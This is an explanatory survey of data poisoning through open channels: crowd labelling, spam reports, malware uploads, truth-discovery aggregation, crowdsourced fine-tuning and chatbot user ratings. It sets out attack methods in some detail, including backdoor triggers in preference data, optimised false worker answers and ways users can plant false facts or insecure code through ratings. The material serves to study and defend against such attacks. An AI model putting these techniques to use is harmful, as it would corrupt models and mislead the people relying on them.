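# Data poisoning through open contributions: crowdsourced labels, trading data and the public web

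## Why open contributions expose a model

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through the examples it learns from. To build a spam filter, for example, a developer can collect many messages, mark each one as spam or not spam, and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until its answers mostly agree with the marks. Anyone who can alter the messages or the marks can therefore alter the filter without access to its code. A related attack places false content where a model will read it after training, such as in a news feed.

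Both attacks are easiest against the many systems that now take data from the public. Image classifiers are trained on labels from paid strangers, chatbots are trained on web text that anyone could have written, and some trading programs trade on news headlines. A contributor is anyone who can add data to such a system through its ordinary public channel, without breaking in, such as a crowdworker, a Wikipedia editor or a reader who comments on an article. Most contributors are honest, some are careless, and a few may be submitting false data as part of a planned attack.

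### How data reaches a model

Developers of language models first collect text, mostly with crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page and save copies. The non-profit organisation Common Crawl does much of this work and publishes the results. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, report that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, an open training corpus, and all of the documents in two others, DCLM and FineWeb. An outsider can add text at this stage by publishing it online. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, note that anyone can upload material anonymously to GitHub, where programmers share code, and to the discussion site Reddit.

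Many models also need labels, the answers that the examples should teach. ImageNet, a standard collection for training image-recognition systems, holds over 14 million pictures that people sorted by hand into more than 20,000 categories, according to *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021). An outsider can enter a labelling project by taking the job. Developers of language models use human judgement after a first round of training on raw web text (pretraining). They train the model further on sample answers that people have written. They then ask people to compare pairs of outputs, fit a second model to those preferences, and adjust the first model towards outputs that the second one scores highly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) notes that developers may deliberately draw the material for these later rounds from many participants.

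When several people answer the same question, the system has to combine their answers, a step called aggregation. It can use a majority vote for categories and a mean or median for numbers. Truth discovery estimates each contributor's reliability from the data and weights the answers accordingly. Outsiders have no direct access to this step, but the aggregation rule determines how many of them must agree on a false answer before it becomes the recorded value.

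Web text next goes through filters. In the procedure that Graf and colleagues reproduce, software first extracts the plain text from a page, leaving out menus and other boilerplate. Rules then drop documents that come from blocked addresses, have the wrong length or are repetitive. One classifier keeps pages in English, another scores their quality, and a further step removes duplicates. None of these steps checks whether a statement is true. Outsiders cannot change the filters, but they can sometimes test a text against them before planting it, because developers have released several of the tools. Graf and colleagues assume an attacker who does this.

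Outsiders normally have no access to training, unless a model keeps training on users' messages or newly submitted files after its release. Most finished language models also read new material while in use. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds documents relevant to a user's question and adds them to the model's input. An agent, a model that takes actions such as placing orders, may continuously read prices, news and posts. An outsider can reach either kind of system just by publishing something it will fetch.

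### Why developers keep these channels open

The most obvious reason is cost. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) observe in *Wild Patterns Reloaded* that many organisations lack the time and money to gather and label data themselves, so they collect it from sources they cannot vouch for. Sharing datasets spreads the expense, but thousands of researchers reuse the same few, and a fault in one passes to every model that learns from it. Lohn considers it virtually impossible for a developer to establish who shaped all the components of a system. His example of a supply chain includes Hugging Face, a company that distributes models and datasets. Almost a thousand people had contributed to its resources by 2021.

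Training sets for large language models are too big for even a rich developer to inspect fully. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of training text. One person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need roughly 60,000 years to read that much. Developers also can't easily limit themselves to closely monitored sources. Wikipedia, which volunteers watch closely, accounts for 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3.

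Models also need fresh data. A spam filter that stopped learning last year will miss this year's spam, and a trading agent that ignores today's news is of little use. But continuous updating exposes a model to attack. NIST describes three real incidents, involving a chatbot, a mail filter and a malware-classification service, in which the attackers acted after release and relied on the model to keep learning from new samples. Retrieval avoids retraining because a developer can change the information a system uses by changing the documents behind it, but an outsider can also change that information by adding a document.

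### Attacks on training and attacks on inputs

Data poisoning means supplying false or crafted training data so that the resulting model errs in a way the attacker wants. Cinà and colleagues sort the attacks by aim. An indiscriminate attack raises the model's error on all inputs; a targeted attack makes it fail on particular inputs; and a backdoor attack makes it fail whenever a signal the attacker chose is present. Indiscriminate attacks are the easiest to notice because routine accuracy monitoring usually reveals them.

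Label flipping is poisoning that changes only the labels. In Lohn's example, a data collector labels a picture of a fighter jet as a passenger jet, and a system trained on the picture will tend to make the same mistake. He adds that such a crude swap may be too easy to detect. Some contributors control the example but not its label. In malware classification, for example, an attacker can submit files to a threat-intelligence service, but anti-virus software labels them. Researchers call poisoning under that restriction "clean-label", and the attacker has to craft the example itself.

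A backdoor is behaviour that a model has learned from poisoned data and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Gu and colleagues gave the first demonstration, BadNets, in 2017. They added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a single target class. Training favours features that predict the label, and the patch predicted it perfectly in the altered images, so the classifier learned to assign any picture with the patch to the target class. The classifier can still label pictures without the patch correctly, so a test on clean data may not reveal the backdoor. Large neural networks are well suited to learning both behaviours because they can memorise a few odd examples with little loss of performance on normal ones (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, 2025). To use a backdoor, the attacker must both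 poison the training data and later put the trigger in an input.

Information injection attacks a trained model without changing its parameters, by planting false content that the model reads while in use. *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes the version that targets retrieval, in which the attacker adds a false statement to the document collection, the search system retrieves it, and the model repeats it as an answer.

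Information injection exploits a different weakness from prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions and its data in one stream of text, so an attacker can hide a command in a web page and the model may obey it. Information injection contains no command. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), a study of trading agents, separates the control plane (the agent's instructions and tools) from the data plane (the information it is supposed to act on). Strict instructions give the control plane some protection, but an agent that follows them perfectly will still trade on a false report.

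The difference also matters for detection. *Utility Under Attack* (2026), which examines false entries in agents' stored memory, argues that a scanner can recognise an instruction addressed to a model by its form, whereas a plain false sentence has the same vocabulary, structure and style as a true one. That seems right if the scanner has only the text. A checker that could consult other sources, or knew who wrote the sentence, would have more evidence.

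### Random error and coordinated error

Developers who rely on crowds expect mistakes and plan for them. Suppose that five people label each item, that there are two possible labels, and that each person is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote goes wrong only when three or more of them err on the same item:

P(wrong majority) = 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

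If five labellers each independently mislabel a fifth of the items, the majority label is wrong on 5.8% of them. With fifteen such labellers, it is wrong on about 0.4%. This is the usual argument for asking many people, and it works well when the errors come from carelessness.

The protection from a majority vote among five labellers depends on their making errors independently. Suppose an attacker holds one of the five places and always gives the wrong answer on a chosen item, while the other four labellers err at their usual rate. The majority on that item is then wrong 18% of the time. With two places the figure is 49%, and with three the attacker decides the item every time. One person can hold all three places through a Sybil attack, which uses many accounts that look independent. Where accounts are free, raising the number of labellers from five to fifteen only means that the attacker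 has to open more accounts.

An attacker can also concentrate false labels on one item. In a dataset of 10,000 items with five labels each, falsifying three of the five labels on one item gives the false label a majority there but changes only 0.006% of all labels. Average accuracy barely moves, and a developer who checks a random sample will almost certainly miss the false labels, but the chosen item will certainly be wrong. A low average error rate therefore gives little assurance to someone who depends on one particular item.

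The choice of aggregation rule can make poisoning harder but doesn't prevent it. If four contributors report a price as 99, 100, 100 and 101 and a fifth reports 1,000, the mean is 280 and the median is still 100. A single false report can shift the mean by any amount, but an attacker needs a majority of the reports to control the median. He can get that majority with a Sybil attack, in which one person contributes through many fake accounts.

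During training, random labelling errors pull a model in many directions and partly cancel out, while label flips selected by an attacker all pull the same way. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes experiments from 2011 in which Biggio and colleagues applied both kinds to support vector machines, classifiers that draw a boundary between two groups of examples. Flipping the labels of a deliberately chosen subset could poison even models whose training was meant to make them robust. NIST cautions that simple label flipping may need a large percentage of the data to ruin a model's overall performance. The two findings are compatible because the amount of poisoned data needed depends heavily on how much damage the attacker wants to do.

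Labelers can also make the same errors without an attacker. Developers increasingly use language models to produce labels, and Evertz and colleagues warn that such labels can look correct but contain subtle flaws. Answers from the same model tend to share errors, so five of them provide not much more evidence than one.

### Early history

Research on poisoning is about twenty years old and began in computer security. In 2006 Perdisci and colleagues misled Polygraph, a system that derived signatures of internet worms from network traffic, by feeding it suspicious traffic with fake patterns. NIST calls this the first known poisoning attack, though Zhao and colleagues credit Barreno and colleagues for work from the same year. In another early attack, Nelson and colleagues trained a spam filter on spam full of words from legitimate mail, which made it reject legitimate mail. The first defences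 followed in 2008 and 2009. Cretu and colleagues trained several models on different parts of the data and had them vote on which samples to discard, while Nelson and colleagues excluded any sample that lowered accuracy when added. According to Cinà and colleagues, researchers first formulated an indiscriminate attack as an optimisation problem in 2012. In this attack, the attacker predicts the result of training on each possible set of flipped labels and picks the most damaging set. Targeted and backdoor attacks both date from 2017.

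### Four questions to ask of any open channel

Contributors range from anybody with a browser to people who have passed a test or built up a record on a platform. What they know also matters. Many published attacks give the attacker full knowledge of the model and its training data, which is useful for finding the worst case, but an ordinary contributor has no such knowledge. Graf and colleagues assume much less. Their attacker uses the web as any visitor would and doesn't know which pages a crawler will save. An impressive result achieved with full knowledge of the model may be weak evidence of what a commenter could do.

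The poison budget is the amount of poisoned data an attack needs, which can be a share of the dataset or a fixed number of items. If an attacker needs to poison 1% of the data, a larger dataset is safer, but if a fixed number of items is enough, adding data gives no protection. Graf and colleagues cite work in which about 250 documents planted a backdoor in a pretrained model, regardless of the model's size.

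A platform can screen contributions as they arrive, a developer can clean the dataset before training, and someone can monitor the model's behaviour afterwards. Cleaning assumes that poison must differ from normal data to have any effect. According to NIST, cleaning works better when the attacker controls a fairly large part of the data than when the attack is small and stealthy. Certified defences instead provide a proven limit on what a given number of poisoned samples can do. With live data there may be no time for most of these defences, because a trading agent can act on a report before anyone has read it.

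Poisoning is harder to undo in a trained model than in a retrieval collection. An operator who finds a false document in a retrieval collection can delete it, and the next answer will not be based on it. To repair a trained model, the developer has to find the poisoned samples and then either retrain, possibly from scratch, or use an approximate method that adjusts the parameters to remove the samples' influence. Approximate methods need less computation but offer weaker guarantees. These repairs also don't reverse consequences outside the system. For example, deleting a false news item does not cancel an order that an agent has already executed.

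## Labels and examples submitted by the crowd

Gmail users can report that a message in their spam folder is not spam, and those reports become training labels for Google's spam classifier. Spammers can file the same reports. In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), Bursztein, who worked on Gmail's defences, counts at least four large-scale attempts to skew the classifier this way between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He says the most advanced spammer groups regularly make such attempts.

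A spammer can carry out a label-flipping attack by sending mail to accounts he controls and reporting it as legitimate, so that he supplies both the example and its label. If enough of these reports enter the training data, the classifier learns to associate the spam's wording and senders with legitimate mail and lets later copies through.

In earlier laboratory work, Nelson and colleagues made a spam filter unusable by controlling only 1% of its training messages. A second attack, which required good knowledge of the message to be blocked, kept that message out of the victim's inbox 90% of the time. In *Lessons learned while protecting Gmail*, Bursztein, Lidzborski and Eranti (2016) put Gmail's traffic at hundreds of billions of messages a week, so 1% would be billions. An attacker would need far fewer if user reports count for more in training than ordinary mail does, and Bursztein warns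 developers against giving those reports too much weight.

His account is good evidence that people attack a working classifier through its labels. He does not say how many false reports the spammers filed or whether any extra spam got through, so we can't tell how often such attacks succeed.

Bursztein recommends three precautions. A developer can limit how much of the training data comes from any small group of users or internet addresses, for example by giving each further report from the same user less weight. Before a new classifier goes live, the developer can run it and the old one on the same mail and check where they disagree. The new classifier should also have to pass a fixed test on a curated set of attacks and normal messages. The first precaution depends on how well the developer can tell users apart, and Bursztein blames such limits for much of the black market in accounts.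 The other two should catch a large shift in the classifier, but they could easily miss an attack that helps one sender.

User feedback can also do harm when no model is trained on it. In 2017 a group from the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to push it down the rankings in Google's and Apple's app stores. Bursztein advises never letting reports trigger a penalty directly, and checking first whether they are authentic.

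### Altered malware samples

The VirusTotal service scans any uploaded file with the products of more than 70 security vendors and returns all their verdicts. Researchers often use these verdicts to label malware collections. As in other clean-label poisoning, an outsider chooses the files but not their labels.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes a case in which someone may have exploited this arrangement. The security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. It found that many samples had arrived through VirusTotal within a short time. All had the same compile time, and their code was 74% to 98% similar. An unknown person had produced the variants from one original file using metame, a program that rewrites a file's code. Some variants no longer ran but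 still received the family's label.

PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning*, which reproduces steps of the case, adds that several vendors began to classify the variants as ransomware and that the files poisoned the data used to train detection models. This harm is plausible, because a detector trained on broken files may treat some harmless fragment of code as a sign of ransomware. Removing exact duplicates would not help, because every variant is a slightly different file. A vote among scanners would not help much either if they all look for the same fragments.

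However, neither account compares a detection model before and after the uploads, so it is still unknown whether any detector became worse. MITRE names no culprit and gives no motive, and somebody who was only trying out metame could have left the same traces. The case does show that an outsider can get many odd files labelled as ransomware.

### How truth discovery weights its workers

The public accounts of Gmail and VirusTotal don't include the number of false contributions needed to change a result. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, using a simpler setting where workers submit numbers, such as a score for the emotion in a text, and a server combines them. They attacked truth discovery, a method that weights workers by their estimated reliability and so should resist bad workers better than a plain average.

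Their main target is a method called CRH (conflict resolution on heterogeneous data). CRH gives all workers equal weights at the start and then alternates between two steps. It first computes a weighted mean of the answers to each item:

result for an item = sum of (weight × answer) ÷ sum of weights

The sums run over the workers who answered that item. CRH then holds the results fixed and updates the weight of every worker:

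weight of a worker = log(total error of all workers ÷ error of this worker)

A worker's error is the sum of the squared distances between his answers and the current results. A worker responsible for half the total error gets a weight of log 2, or about 0.7, and one responsible for a twentieth gets log 20, or about 3.0. CRH then recomputes the results with the new weights, updates the weights again, and repeats both steps until the values stabilize.

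The server does not know the true values, so the second formula measures error as the distance from the crowd's own result. CRH therefore gives more weight to workers who agree with the others, on the assumption that they are more accurate. This is reasonable when workers err independently, because a worker who is often far from the rest is then probably careless. But an attacker can agree with the others on most items to build up a high weight, then use it to sway the results on the few items he cares about.

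### Why moderate lies do more damage

In an invented example of the effect, four honest workers and one attacker have already answered some items. Each honest worker has a squared error of 25 on those items, while the attacker, who answered carefully, has a squared error of 1. All four honest workers then answer 50 on another item, and the attacker wants a higher result.

Suppose the attacker answers 90. The first round weights all workers equally, which gives a result of 58. The attacker is 32 away from it, which adds 1,024 to his error, while each honest worker is 8 away, which adds 64. The new weights are about 0.3 for the attacker and 2.7 for each of the others, and the result falls to 51.1. Further rounds bring it down to about 50.1. By then this one item adds nearly 1,600 to the attacker's error, so his good record does almost nothing to preserve his weight.

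If he answers 58 instead, the result settles at about 51.1. This smaller lie shifts the result about eight times as far as the larger one, because his answer still gets roughly two-thirds of the weight of an honest worker's.

| Attacker's answer | Plain average | CRH result | Attacker's weight | Each honest worker's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 51.0 | 51.3 | 2.11 | 1.52 |
| 58 | 51.6 | 51.1 | 1.16 | 1.76 |
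| 70 | 54.0 | 50.4 | 0.23 | 2.96 |
| 90 | 58.0 | 50.1 | 0.06 | 4.21 |

CRH does very well against the crude lies in the bottom rows. When the attacker answers 55, it does slightly worse than the plain average, because his record gives him more weight than any honest worker has. His record also increases his influence when he answers 58. If his earlier error were 25, like everyone else's, that answer would move the result only to 50.8.

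A shift of about one point on one item is small. The method is more useful to an attacker who controls several workers, can target many items and uses a computer to choose the answers.

### The attack on real data

Fang and colleagues write the choice of answers as an optimisation problem. The attacker picks his false answers so as to maximise

average over targeted items of (result after the attack − result before the attack)²

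under two conditions. Each false answer must lie between the lowest and the highest honest answer to the same item, so that a check for outliers won't reject it. And the result after the attack has to be the one that CRH itself would compute from the honest and false answers together. The second condition makes the problem hard, because every change in a false answer also changes the weights, which in turn change the effect of all the other false answers. Fang and colleagues approximate a solution by running CRH on the current answers, moving each false answer a little in the direction that increases the damage, and repeating.

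The attack was tested on Emotion, a dataset in which 38 workers scored 700 texts between −100 and 100 for the strength of an emotion such as surprise. Each text had ten scores, and the attack targeted 60 of the texts. Four attackers were added to make 10% of the workers malicious, and under the experiment's rules each targeted text received one false score alongside its ten honest ones. The average error rose to 93.69.

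That number is a mean squared distance, so the typical shift is its square root, about 9.7 points on a 200-point scale, rather than almost half the scale. Fang and colleagues measure the distance from the result that CRH gave without the attackers, not from the true strength of the emotion, so the error before the attack was zero by definition. A shift therefore doesn't always mean a loss of accuracy, because on some texts the honest result may have been wrong and the attack could have moved it closer to the truth.

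Even so, a shift of 9.7 points is large for 60 false scores, which make up less than 1% of the scores in the dataset. If all workers had equal weights, one score among eleven would have to be about 107 points away from the honest average to move the result that far, but the attackers had to stay within the range of the honest scores. Their scores therefore very probably carried much more than an equal share of the weight. In a separate test with 20% malicious workers, Fang and colleagues found that the attackers had higher weights than the honest workers.

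Their explanation is that the attacker gives up on some targets. Where a false answer would achieve little, he answers much like everyone else, and the weight he earns there makes his other answers count for more. The weight formula may be a second cause. As Fang and colleagues print it, the formula adds up a worker's errors without dividing by the number of his answers, so a worker who answers few items gets a high weight almost automatically. An average honest worker in Emotion gave about 184 scores, while four attackers who share 60 targets need to give only 15 each. This can't be the whole explanation, because the attack also worked against a second method, the Gaussian truth model, which accounts for the number of answers.

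Two simpler attacks did less damage. In one, malicious workers gave random answers within the honest range, and the error rose only slightly even as the number of malicious workers grew. In the other, they always gave the highest honest answer. Neither attack accounts for its effect on the weights.

The 93.69 figure also depends on the attacker knowing the aggregation method and every honest answer. Fang and colleagues argue that this happens in practice, for instance where weather stations publish their readings. It seems less likely on a labelling platform, where a worker would normally see only the items assigned to her. Fang and colleagues also tested attackers who saw only some of the honest answers to the targeted items. These attackers did less damage the less they saw, but in most cases they still did more than the simpler attacks. Some of the ways Fang and colleagues suggest for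 getting those answers, such as stealing workers' passwords, go beyond what an ordinary contributor can do.

### Two defences and their limits

Fang and colleagues propose two changes to the aggregation. The first, the median of weighted averages, keeps the CRH weights but replaces the weighted mean. For each item, the server sorts the answers by value, divides them into a few groups, computes a weighted average within each group and takes the median of those averages.

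Suppose eight honest workers answer 44, 46, 47, 49, 51, 53, 54 and 56, and two attackers both answer 90. With equal weights and five groups of two, the group averages are 45, 48, 52, 55 and 90. The median is 52, while the plain average of all ten answers is 58. If the attackers had answered 56 instead, the median would still be 52, but the plain average would be only 51.2. The defence therefore offers little protection against moderate lies, and it hinders a careful attacker less than a clumsy one.

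The server does not need to know that an attack is under way to use the defence, which reduced the damage in the experiments. The defence weakened as the share of attackers grew and false answers entered more of the groups. On a dataset of temperature forecasts for US cities, with 30% of the workers malicious, the mean squared shift was still 14.57, or typically about 3.8 degrees.

The second defence tries to find and remove the attackers. For each worker, the server computes how much the results would change without that worker, and averages the squared change over the items the worker answered. It removes the workers with the largest influence and runs CRH on the rest. This worked better than the median in the tests of Fang and colleagues, but they caution against a direct comparison because the server also has to know that someone is attacking and how many workers are malicious. Without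 an attack, a server that removed the most influential tenth of its workers would lose only honest people, possibly including a specialist who is right where the others are wrong.

The influence score can also understate the combined effect of attackers who push a result in the same direction, because it leaves out only one worker at a time. If there are three such attackers and the server leaves one out, the other two keep the result near its false value. Fang and colleagues report that both defences can fail when the share of malicious workers is high.

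### Careless workers and copied answers

Most bad labels probably come from people who are tired, hurried or unqualified. The random attack in the experiments above is a fair model of a worker who clicks without reading, and it did little damage. Truth discovery was designed to handle such workers, and it soon stops giving weight to their answers because they are so far from everyone else's.

Workers who paste in answers from a chatbot may intend no harm and only want to finish sooner, but they are a harder case. When several of them submit the same errors from the same model, CRH can't distinguish this from independent agreement.

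Suppose that six workers answer many items and are all equally accurate, with an average squared error of 25 each. Three of them work alone, and the other three copy from one chatbot. The copied answers are identical, so they pull the result towards themselves and then appear closer to it. After one update the three copiers hold 64% of the total weight, and when CRH settles they hold about 80%. A plain average of the six would have a mean squared error of 8.3. The error of the CRH result is about 16, nearly twice as large, although nobody has attacked anything. (The numbers are again invented, but the calculation uses the two CRH formulas unchanged.)

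Careless copying and a planned attack can both produce a group of workers whose answers agree too closely. A requester who punishes every such group as attackers will treat some lazy workers unfairly, but excusing them all will let some attackers through. The items that the group gets wrong offer some evidence of the cause. If the workers copied from the same chatbot, their errors should be spread across the items that are hard for it, whereas an attacker's errors should be concentrated on the items he wants to change. The attackers described by Fang and colleagues weaken this evidence by answering normally on some of their targets.

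### Contributions that make a model leak

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, used poisoned contributions to make a model reveal what other people had contributed, rather than to change an answer as in the attacks described so far. They studied supervised fine-tuning, the later round of training on questions with sample answers. Some developers have asked the public for such examples, and others have kept users' conversations with a hosted chatbot. The questions can contain private details or specialist knowledge that a company has paid to collect.

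The attacker submits an ordinary question with its answer. He also submits a second record, whose prompt asks for a question on the same topic, such as matrices, and whose reply is the question from the first record. Both records are accurate and on topic, so both would pass a check for wrong answers. A model trained on many such pairs learns to respond to the name of a topic with a question from its training data. Furukawa and Oprea found that the model also responds with questions the attacker had never seen.

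After the model's release, the attacker asks it for questions on about 400 topics in mathematics and programming and collects roughly 40,000 replies. He sees only the text of the replies and doesn't need to know which model the developer started from. He uses a smaller model on his own computer to score how predictable each reply is, and the scores help him decide which topics to ask about more. The theory is that a surprising question is more likely to come from the private data than from general knowledge.

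The main experiments added 100 poisoned records to 5,040 ordinary ones, or about 2% of the total. Furukawa and Oprea counted how many of the other contributors' questions the models repeated almost word for word. The table gives the percentages for the four models and two public datasets they tested.

| Model | OpenMathInstruct, no poison | OpenMathInstruct, poisoned | AceReason, no poison | AceReason, poisoned |
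|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.84 | 6.48 | 1.19 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.31 | 2.77 | 1.90 | 6.07 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1.85 | 4.47 | 1.21 | 5.53 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.38 | 8.44 | 1.84 | 2.59 |

The highest figure, 8.44%, is about 425 of the 5,040 questions, compared with about 120 without poison. Every model leaked more after poisoning, but the increase varied widely. It was negligible for Qwen2.5-7B on AceReason, and three of the four models leaked heavily on only one of the two datasets. The columns without poison also matter to contributors, because fine-tuning exposes some private questions even without poisoning. Before fine-tuning, the same models produced at most about half a per cent of the questions.

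Leakage appears to depend more on the number of poisoned records than on their share of the data. Fifty poisoned records raised the leakage rate for Qwen2.5-14B on OpenMathInstruct to 8.84%, slightly above the rate with 100, and leakage stayed similar when Furukawa and Oprea changed the size of the fine-tuning dataset. Making more requests increased leakage and extracted 19.31% of the OpenMathInstruct questions from Qwen2.5-7B.

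An attacker who can only chat with a hosted model has less control, because the model writes the replies that go into the training data. With this form of the attack, the rate for Qwen2.5-14B on OpenMathInstruct was 3.49%, still above the 2.38% without poison. Developers can reduce the leakage by training the model only on the answers in each record, not on the questions, but poisoning still increased it in most of the settings tested.

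These experiments used public datasets and fairly small models, so they exposed no one's private questions. The percentages also don't reflect how hard it would be for an attacker to pick out the real training questions, which are only a small part of the tens of thousands of replies he holds. Furukawa and Oprea could identify the matches because they had the original data for comparison. They used it again when they tested whether an attacker could train a copy of the model, picking the 5,040 replies that most resembled the true questions. Even then, poisoning improved the copy only modestly. On one measure of similarity to the original dataset's answers, the score rose from 30.3 without poison to 31.0 with it. Poisoning therefore gives little help to someone trying to copy the model's skills, and the main risk is to people whose questions contain private information.

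Filtering the contributions before training mostly failed. Furukawa and Oprea tried three programs that look for unusual text and a language model that judged the quality of each record. Most of these tests found none of the poisoned records. The best one caught 39% of them, and 63% of the records it flagged were not poisoned. Such results would be expected if the poisoned records look like ordinary mathematics homework. The attack depends on the same question appearing as the reply in one record and as the question in another. Searching for such pairs might work better, at least until attackers began to reword them.

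## Feedback from chatbot users and votes on leaderboards

Some developers train their chatbots on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to replies. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) list three reasons why developers have seen little risk in this. First, the ratings of many honest users should outweigh those of one malicious user. Second, many researchers believe that training on ratings changes a model's tone and style more than its knowledge. Third, users can only rate text that the model has written, so they can't add their own sentences to the training data.

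### What happened to Tay

Microsoft's Tay is the best-known case of users corrupting a chatbot. Microsoft released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and shut it down about 16 hours later because it was posting racist and other offensive messages. The Next Web (2016) reported that the company had built in several filters and tested Tay with a small group of users. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice-president, blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability.

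There is little public evidence that the episode was data poisoning, though people often describe it that way. According to PCWorld, Lee did not explain how the attack worked, and many people believed that Tay both repeated and learned the phrases that users told it to "repeat after me". A program can repeat a phrase without any change to its parameters. Poisoning would mean that Tay later used the phrases with people who had not asked for them. *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (The Hacker News, 2016) reported that some of the offensive tweets were not echoes. Tay may have learned to write those tweets from its attackers, but they may also have come from its original training data or from the hostile messages it was answering.

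### From clicks to training

Preference tuning is the round of training that adjusts a chatbot towards replies people prefer. In its classic version, a second model, called the reward model, learns to score replies from preference pairs, each with a prompt, two replies and a record of which one someone preferred. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, describe the usual way to link scores to choices, a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

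P(people prefer reply A to reply B) = e^a ÷ (e^a + e^b)

Here a and b are the scores of the two replies. Equal scores give each reply a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead gives reply A a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the recorded choices are as probable as possible under this formula.

The developer then uses the scores to train the chatbot. In one simple method, best-of-N, the chatbot writes several replies to each prompt, and the developer trains it on the reply that the reward model scores highest. The developer can repeat this for several rounds. The effect of a bias in the reward model then tends to grow, because after each round the chatbot writes more of the replies that the reward model favours.

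Some newer methods don't use a reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) needs only single replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and makes liked replies more probable and disliked ones less probable relative to a frozen copy of the model. Both methods adjust the probability of the whole reply, so a user who clicks thumbs-up because an answer was friendly also reinforces any false statement in it.

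### Poisoned preference pairs

Early studies of poisoned preferences usually gave the attacker control of the replies as well as the ratings. Baumgärtner and colleagues considered an advertiser who wants a chatbot to praise a brand or criticize a competitor. They took two public preference datasets and had a language model rewrite good replies to mention one of six names, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer, in a positive or negative tone. They then added pairs in which the rewritten reply was marked as preferred, and others in which a reply with the wrong tone was marked as rejected. The added pairs made up 1% of one dataset and 4.6% of the other.

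The poisoned reward models preferred the rewritten reply to the original good one in 80% to 95% of comparisons, depending on the dataset and the tone. Reward models trained on clean data preferred it in about 22% of comparisons on one dataset and 65% on the other. The poisoned models' accuracy on ordinary pairs did not fall, so a routine test would not have revealed the poison.

Baumgärtner and colleagues then trained chatbots for three rounds and counted an attack as successful if the share of replies mentioning the planted name in the intended tone kept rising and reached at least 10%. By that standard, 18 of the 24 combinations of name, tone and dataset succeeded. In ten of the twelve positive cases, the chatbot praised the name in at least 95% of its replies. Negative opinions were harder to plant, and in five of the negative cases the chatbot criticized the name in 3% of its replies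 or fewer. Users would soon notice a chatbot that brought up Coca Cola in almost every answer, so a real advertiser would need a weaker or more selective attack.

These attacks poisoned both the sample answers used to fine-tune the chatbot and the data later used to train the reward model. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to choose among a poisoned chatbot's replies, it rarely picked one with the planted name unless most of the replies contained that name. They suggest that developers get the two sets of data from different sources, so that an attacker has to poison both.

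In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested a backdoor version of the attack on 22 models. They edited 3% of the pairs in a dataset so that the preferred reply mentioned a chosen name when the question ended with a certain short sentence. Averaged over four names, this trigger increased how often the name appeared by less than one percentage point in Yi-1.5-9b and by 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14b. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. In the Qwen-2.5 series, the increase was 8 points for the smallest model and 78 points for one nearly thirty times as large, while in the Yi series the larger model was more resistant.

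Fu and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned pairs and found that the frequency of the name grew roughly exponentially with it. For the name "Tesla" and the model Llama-3-8b, they fitted this line:

log(frequency) = 143.37 × share of poisoned pairs − 7.41

By this formula, the model would mention Tesla in about 0.06% of replies without poison, 0.25% with 1% of the pairs poisoned, 1.1% with 2% and 4.5% with 3%. Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially alter a model's behaviour. In this example, however, mentions are still negligible with 1% poison, though four times as frequent as without it. Tesla was the hardest of the four names to plant in Llama-3-8b. Mentions of the easiest, "Trump", rose by 86 percentage points with 3% poison.

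### How an ordinary user can reward a false reply

An ordinary chatbot user chooses the prompt and the rating, but he can't edit preference pairs or write the model's reply. Hillel and colleagues found a way for him to get his own sentence into the training data. Their attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true sentence and a false one and to answer with its choice. He clicks thumbs-up when the false sentence comes up, and he can click thumbs-down when the true one does. The provider's records then contain a false statement that the model wrote and a user liked.

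Ordering the model to repeat the false sentence would work less well. Training raises the probability of a liked reply, which can't rise if the model is already certain to give that reply. When the model chooses between two replies, training pushes it toward the liked one in proportion to 1 − p, where p is that reply's current probability. This factor is 0.01 at p = 0.99 and fifty times as large, 0.5, at p = 0.5, so a coin toss between the two replies is close to ideal for the attacker.

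The attacker also needs what the model learns to affect its answers to other users, who will not ask for a random choice. In the stronger version of the attack, he ends his request with the question he wants to affect, such as "What is a wag?" (a wag is an animal that Hillel and colleagues invented). The model learns to connect the false sentence with that question, and may still connect them when somebody asks the question on its own.

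Current models often comply with such requests. GPT-5 gave the planted sentence in 43% of trials and Qwen2.5-7B in 47%. Zephyr-7B, the small open model used in most of the experiments, gave it in 68%, sometimes with extra text around it.

### Invented facts, false news and insecure code

Hillel and colleagues tried to plant three kinds of content: claims that invented animals exist, false financial news such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index, and insecure code that connects to financial websites without checking their identity. In the standard set-up, they trained Zephyr-7B with KTO on 2,000 ratings, 200 from the simulated attacker and the rest from a public dataset.

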